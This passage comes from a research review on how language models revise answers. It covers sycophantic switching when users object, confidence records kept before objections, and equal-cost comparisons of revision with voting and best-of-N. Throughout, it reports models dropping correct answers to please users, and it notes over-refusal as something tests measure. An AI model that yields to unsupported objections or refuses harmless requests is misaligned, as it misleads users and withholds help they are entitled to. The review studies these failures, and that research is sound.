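Longer replies led the models to fix many more wrong answers but didn't make them better at keeping correct ones, since the break rate stayed about the same or rose. OLMo-2's small drop in accuracy could be due to chance, though its fix rate was also slightly too low to offset the answers it broke.

It is less clear that the challenge itself helped. The model's first answer was the letter with the highest probability, chosen without any reasoning, so the model could reason about the question only after the user objected. Lee didn't test reasoning without a challenge, and a single pass with 1,024 tokens of reasoning might have gained just as much.

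Reply length probably explains part of the difference between Lee's results and Tran's, since Tran's experiment asked for short answers without reasoning. The kind of question matters too, because a model can work through four options, or sometimes fix an error by switching at random, but it can't reason its way to a trivia answer it doesn't remember. Neither difference accounts for Tran's 60% break rate, though, because Qwen3-4B changed only 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones when it gave short replies. The models, the questions and the wording of the challenge all differed, so we can't tell which was responsible.

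The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on when it happens. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models that reasoned before their first answer still had that reasoning in context when the peers disagreed, and they became more likely to keep wrong answers. In Lee's experiment, the models had no earlier reasoning in context. The peers also named a specific answer, whereas Lee's user only expressed doubt.

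### Why fewer changes may not mean more honesty

A model may also yield because it was already unsure of its answer, not to flatter the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled seven models' answers to each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new, wrong option. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions where its samples had all agreed and on 77% of those where they hadn't. But uncertainty explains only a small part of the switching overall, since leaving out the uncertain cases lowered the average rate by just 2 to 3 percentage points on each of the four sets of questions.

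Models also defer to sources other than the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. They also deferred to the user about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Training for approval could still have produced this deference, but it doesn't seem to depend on the user seeing the answer.

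Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had got wrong, for which they suggested the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a source described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it was also much less willing to accept suggestions from the trustworthy source. Half of the suggestions were right. If the percentages average over right and wrong suggestions, Opus accepted at most 54% of the trustworthy source's correct suggestions, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of its false ones.

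Sonnet's behaviour may be reasonable, since it was told the source was reliable. A credible correction changes what a model has grounds to assert, so a model that ignores one and repeats its answer with the same confidence is overclaiming. A model also asserts something without grounds when it changes its answer in response to an unsupported objection, and counting changed answers detects only this second error. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the recent models).

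Lee found an extreme case of this trade-off by altering Qwen3-4B's hidden states. The intervention reduced the break rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the fix rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. These rates also don't measure dishonesty in the rest of the reply. For example, OLMo-2 began about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", even though it usually kept its correct answers.

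### Recording confidence before the objection

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes a method that tries to make models more selective about revising by having them commit to an assessment before anyone objects. The model privately lists the main claims its work depends on, its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and its evidence, such as a passing test. When the user replies, the model identifies the claims the reply concerns. If the objection is vague and the model's confidence in those claims is at least 0.5, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the objection is specific, the model checks it and revises only the claims in which its confidence then falls below 0.5.

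In one coding session, the user said some cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The ordinary agent apologised and rewrote the code, which broke three of 153 passing tests. The agent with a record left the code alone and asked which case needed changing.

Bui tested five of Google's Gemini models. In reviews of code, the share of correct judgements that models reversed after a complaint fell from 12.2% to 0.02%, but the complaints contained no information, so a model that ignored them all would have scored perfectly. A test on 100 reports and calculations is more informative because 25 of them had real faults. When the models wrote a record before reading the complaint, they spoiled 9 of the 75 sound drafts, compared with 41 without a record, and repaired 23 of the 25 faulty ones, compared with 24. The timing mattered, because models that wrote the same record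 after reading the complaint spoiled 34 sound drafts.

The record itself may matter less than the rule that comes with it, which tells the model to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence. In a test on 476 difficult exam questions, half of the user's hints were right and half were wrong. Each model's score was the average of how often it resisted wrong hints and how often it accepted right ones. The full method raised four models' scores by 6 to 7 points, and the rule alone brought them to within 3 points of the full method, usually within 1.

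On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions, the method made models less receptive to valid corrections. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Bui's combined scores:

| Gemini model | Right answers broken, ordinary | Right answers broken, with record | Wrong answers fixed, ordinary | Wrong answers fixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% | 8.3% | 74% | 63% |
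| 3.5 Flash | 9.4% | 5.4% | 64% | 46% |
| 3.6 Flash | 10.8% | 5.8% | 69% | 52% |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.9% | 6.4% | 61% | 55% |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.5% | 3.6% | 44% | 35% |

Performance fell most in financial analysis, where the smaller models often started with a wrong calculation and most of the user's replies contained a helpful correction. The pass rate fell from 66% to 20% for 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 74% to 42% for 3.8 Flash, and by only 2 points for the stronger 4.0 Argon. A record protects whatever answer the model had when it wrote the record, so it works best when the work is finished and the model has actually checked it.

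In coding sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with genuine bug reports, the four Flash models completed 43.8% of tasks without a record and 27.5% with one. The records also added about 17,500 tokens per session. Writing a record only when the model was unsure cut the extra text to 2,700 tokens and raised completion to 36.2%, still below the 43.8% without records. With these occasional records, 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 genuine bugs instead of 12, but the fix rate across all four models fell from 56% to 46%.

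An agent can also include a complaint in its next record. In one session, the agent correctly kept its work after a vague complaint, but then listed that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version failed five of the six goals the old one had met.

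## Is revision better than other uses of the same computation?

Most experiments on revision compare a revised answer with its own draft. That comparison favours revision, because the revised answer took far more computation to produce. Three rounds of *Self-Refine* take seven calls to the model: one for the draft, three for criticism and three for rewriting. A developer could use those seven calls in other ways, and more computation tends to raise accuracy by itself. In an equal-compute comparison, revision and its alternative generate the same amount of text, so the difference in their results comes from how they use that text.

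### Voting and choosing

The simplest alternative to revision is a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and returns the most common final answer. No one has to recognise the right answer, as long as it comes up more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model correctly answers 42 on 40% of its attempts and scatters the other 60% over many wrong answers. A vote over enough attempts will nearly always return 42. But if one wrong answer came up on 45% of attempts, adding more attempts would make the vote less likely to return 42.

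Votes from the same model also tend to share errors. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, put the value of *n* votes at

*n* / [1 + ρ(*n* − 1)]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.2, seven votes are worth about three independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

Best-of-N selection also generates several answers, but a judge picks one, so it works even for texts whose answers can't be tallied. Niu and colleagues point out that more samples make a good answer more likely to be among them but don't ensure that the judge chooses it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), picking one of eight attempts at random succeeded 57.9% of the time. When a trained critic picked from eight attempts, the success rate rose to 63.6%, and with a better critic it rose to 73.8%.

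### Seven methods at equal cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods against majority voting on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The seven methods included *Self-Refine*, best-of-N, debate and Reflexion, in which the model checks its answer and, if it finds a mistake, reflects on it and tries again. Each model answered 150 school math problems and 150 competition math problems.

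For every question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure how voting accuracy changed with the number of tokens generated. Mirzaei then compared each method with voting at the method's average token count, including the tokens used for criticism and reflection. The study tested only four of the methods on the 7B model, which makes 36 comparisons in all.

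No method was reliably better than voting. Ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own work, and two of those survived a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons. These are the results for the two methods that always revise:

| Model and problems | One attempt | *Self-Refine* | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
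|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, competition | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, school | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, competition | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, school | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, competition | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

At 7B, the two methods scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. But in five of the six rows, *Self-Refine* scored exactly the same as a single attempt, so it did little net damage. It used about five or six times as many tokens as a single attempt for no gain, while voting raised accuracy by several points with the same number of tokens.

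"Forced" Reflexion is Mirzaei's own variant, which always makes three more attempts. He needed it because the 1.5B model marked its first answer as correct on all 300 questions, so the original Reflexion never retried. The original still tied with debate for the best score of the seven methods on school problems (74.0%), using about an eighth as much computation as debate. Someone comparing only accuracy and computation would have wrongly credited reflection for that score. With the 3B model, the original Reflexion did retry, on 23% of the school problems and 69% of the competition problems.

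To test judging separately from sampling, Mirzaei also asked each model to pick the best of eight of its own answers, and compared that pick with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer did better by 5 to 17 points with the two smaller models. With the 7B model, the difference was 2 points or less and could be chance. That model mostly picked the most common answer. When it chose differently and one of the two answers was right, its choice was the right one 20% of the time on school problems and 33% on competition problems.

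These are small models from 2024, and the limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some of the longer solutions. A vote can still produce an answer when a few solutions are unfinished, but a method that relies on a single final answer fails if that answer is cut off. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 competition problems that every method finished with the 7B model, *Self-Refine*'s deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Best-of-N went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 ahead. Mathematics also suits voting unusually well because software can tell when two answers are the same. Prose has no majority answer to count, and Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may beat the weaker alternatives that remain.

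### Why another attempt can beat a second look

A reviser has to read the draft, which takes up room. If a window of *W* tokens has to hold everything the model reads and writes, then a question of *q* tokens, a draft of *m* tokens and an overhead of *c* tokens leave

*W* − *q* − *m* − *c*

for the revision. A fresh attempt doesn't pay the *m*. Nguyen and colleagues tested this mainly on debate, where the models read each other's answers, using models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, its lead was 42 points in a window of 1,200 tokens but less than 1 point at 6,000. Room is therefore unlikely to matter much for current models, whose windows are far larger.

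*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts beat successive revisions in both competition mathematics and programming, using Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Voting over the revised versions, or choosing among them with tests, didn't close the gap. Longer input didn't explain it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming problems with no added text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the question.

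The models did explore less when they could see an earlier solution. They thought for less time, and their new solutions stayed close to the earlier one. For example, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions to one problem both gave 147, with nearly the same faulty argument, when the correct answer was 735. This fits the unchanged scores in Mirzaei's table and Tao and colleagues' finding that a model's own draft rarely helped it.

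Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. Because the revising models did less reasoning, they used less computation per solution, and they might have done better in a test that matched tokens.

### Equal-cost tests that favour revision

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) matched the token limits and got the opposite result. Successive revision beat voting in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models, the largest of which were Kimi-K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With six steps, the large Qwen3 model solved 76.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 30.0% for six independent attempts.

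This is the most direct evidence for revision, but the token limit may explain much of it. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, and a competition solution can need more. An independent attempt that runs out has no answer for the vote. A revision step receives the unfinished work and an instruction to continue the analysis, so the loop may have acted as one long pass. With six steps, every model gained more in mathematics than on graduate-level science questions, where Kimi-K2's lead was only 1.1 points. The competition sets also had 30 problems each, so a 46.7-point lead is 14 problems. Sharma and Chopra also took a vote over the revision steps, so the winning method combined revision with voting.

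With a much larger budget, the choice of method may hardly affect the score. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) reports a score of 90.4 on competition mathematics for successive refinement with 442,000 tokens. A hybrid that writes several drafts at once, condenses them and then refines the result scored 90.6 with the same total. The hybrid would be faster, since only 172,000 of its tokens had to be generated in sequence.

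Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured cost in money. They ran one round of critique and revision with two fairly recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next, on 60 mathematics and 100 programming problems. For the alternatives, the model wrote two answers and a vote or the example tests in the problem chose one, or it wrote three and chose one itself. The cost per problem, in US cents, is in brackets:

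| Model and problems | Single pass | One revision | Two answers, vote or tests | Three answers, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, mathematics | 76.7% (5.1) | 80.0% (9.6) | 78.3% (9.8) | 86.7% (17.6) |
| Qwen3-Next, mathematics | 51.7% (4.8) | 50.0% (5.9) | 51.7% (9.1) | 50.0% (15.6) |
| Flash, programming | 99% (1.3) | 98% (1.7) | 99% (2.7) | 96% (7.7) |
| Qwen3-Next, programming | 76% (1.9) | 76% (2.5) | 82% (3.8) | 75% (8.0) |

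In mathematics, revising an answer cost Flash almost the same as writing two answers, and solved one more problem. The comparison is weak, though, because two answers can only agree or tie in a vote, and ties went to the first, so the second could never change the result. In programming, where the tests could break a tie, writing a second program raised Qwen3-Next's score by six points, while revision didn't raise it. The second program cost 1.3 cents more than the revision. Revision did worst in tasks where the model operated apps over many steps. When Flash reviewed its own progress every two steps, the number of tasks it completed fell from 78 to 55 out of 160.

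A developer can also spend the money on a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 95.0% of the mathematics problems at 10.3 cents each, barely more than the cost of Flash's revision loop.

Revision wins most clearly on a task where the critic has something definite to check. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs that call several tools in turn, such as one that books a hotel. The model first turned the tools' documentation into a checklist for the task. In one condition it used the checklist to choose among five programs, and in another to repair a program over up to five rounds.

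The average success rate was 62% for a single pass, 69% for choosing among five programs and 86% for checklist-based repair, even though repair needed fewer model calls than choosing. In one example, a program tries to exclude hotels with a pool by giving the booking tool a preference that the tool doesn't accept. Choosing can't fix this mistake if all five programs make it, but the reviser can see what to change from the failed checklist item. Free-form *Self-Refine* did worse than a single pass on five of the seven models. The checklist didn't help on tasks that mostly needed a single tool call, and repair did harm when the documentation had the wrong names for the tools' inputs.

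### When to keep the draft

A system that revises only some of its answers saves computation and has fewer chances to make good ones worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* covers 29 open models and three tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (the BoolQ test), school mathematics, and judging whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal claims.

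On BoolQ, eleven models revised the same drafts under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. Accuracy fell on average under all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check, and pressure to switch introduced more errors than it corrected.

The study then trained classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first answer alone whether to revise it. They used features such as the model's confidence, the length of the answer and whether it had the required format. Some results were good and others were not:

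| Model and task | Draft | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal claims | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B's gate kept most of the useful revisions and blocked many of the harmful ones, but Qwen3-Coder's gate gave up a gain of nearly 28 points from revision. Across all the models, gating improved on the drafts by a median of 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 in mathematics and 0.3 on causal claims. The gate beat both always keeping the draft and always revising it in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 in mathematics and 5 of 25 on causal claims. Features of the first answer were thus a weak guide to whether revising would help, partly because a model may be unsure of an answer and still be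 unable to improve it.

Even these results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on questions that hadn't been used to tune it. The mathematics scores are also oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 21.7% of its first answers right, whereas in Mirzaei's experiment it solved about 90% of problems from the same collection in one attempt. The prompts or token limits probably made the drafts worse, so Llama's large gain is weak evidence about the effect of revising a properly written solution.

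The number of revision rounds can also vary. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide after each round whether to continue. It reports an average of 1.4 to 4.8 rounds, using a quarter to half as much computation as a vote with a fixed number of samples.

The safest rule is to return the draft if the revision fails to produce a usable text, which requires no judgement of quality. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, the model meant to choose among three programs often returned no valid choice. Falling back on the first available program raised correct submissions from 376 to 437 out of 500 without extra computation. Flash's only loss from revising a program occurred because the critique ran out of tokens and the loop submitted nothing, although the draft was correct.

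Other systems go back to the best version so far. *CRAFTER* (2026), which draws scientific figures, stops if the first figure passes its checks. Otherwise it runs up to three rounds and restores the best-scoring figure whenever a round makes the figure worse. LeVine and colleagues run the program with the highest score, which may not be the last one. Going back limits the damage from a bad round only if the scores are reliable. Xu and colleagues' translation loop kept a revision only when its score rose, but the translations still didn't improve. An agent also can't revert a draft it has already acted on, for example by sending an email.

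### A fair test for harmlessness and honesty

Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended writing such as advice to a patient, because no two answers will be the same. The natural alternative to revision is best-of-N, which samples many answers and keeps the one a judge scores highest for safety or honesty. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) reports that in one setting, best-of-N gave a safe answer 60.1% of the time with 200 samples and 65.7% with 500. In another setting, 100 samples were enough for 97.2%. Best-of-N may therefore be a strong alternative to revision or one that takes a great deal of computation, depending on the model and the scorer.

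A fair test would give every method the same written principles. Otherwise a loop could do better just because its critic had instructions that the drafting model lacked, as in the *Self-Refine* task that Huang and colleagues re-examined. The test would compare the loop with a single pass that has the principles in its prompt, and with best-of-N judged by the same model that the loop uses as critic. All generated text, including criticism and scoring, would count towards each method's computation. A loop without written criticism would also be worth including, since Bai and colleagues found that large models revised about as well without it.

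The requests should include harmful ones, harmless ones that resemble them, and factual questions for which the evidence is known to be strong, weak or missing. The harmless requests are needed to detect over-refusal, and the factual questions are needed so that raters can tell a justified hedge from a needless one.

People who don't know which method produced each text should do the rating, and no judge used in the revision loop should be among them. The texts should be about the same length. A good explanation sometimes needs more space, though, so results without the length limit would be worth reporting too.

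The test should measure a fix rate and a break rate for each quality. For honesty, removing an unsupported claim is a fix, and making a well-supported claim overconfident or needlessly doubtful is a break. Both rates can also be measured for best-of-N by treating its first sample as the draft.

Such a test has to be fairly large. If 95% of drafts are good and revision fixes 20% of the bad ones, it fixes more drafts than it spoils only if it spoils less than about 1.05% of the good ones. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, researchers would need to revise about 285 good drafts without spoiling any. The 90 harmful requests in Chacón Menke and Tan's study would be far too few, and harmful requests can't reveal needless refusals anyway.

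No study of revision appears to meet all these conditions. *RedDebate* (2025) compares a form of debate with Constitutional AI's self-critique at the same number of revision steps. This can show that one kind of revision is safer than another, but not that revising is better than sampling. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) has a useful control, a plain revision baseline whose critic is given only one answer, while the critic in the main method compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives critique and revision the same number of attempts as other methods, on alignment and reasoning benchmarks. But it counts a question as solved if any of up to 16 answers is correct, although a user gets only one answer.

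Older experiments each supply a different part of this comparison. Ji and colleagues used double-blind raters, but the raters compared edited answers with their drafts. Liu and colleagues' translation study included harmless sentences, so both rates can be calculated. However, its control was a safety prompt before the translation rather than several translations using the same amount of computation.
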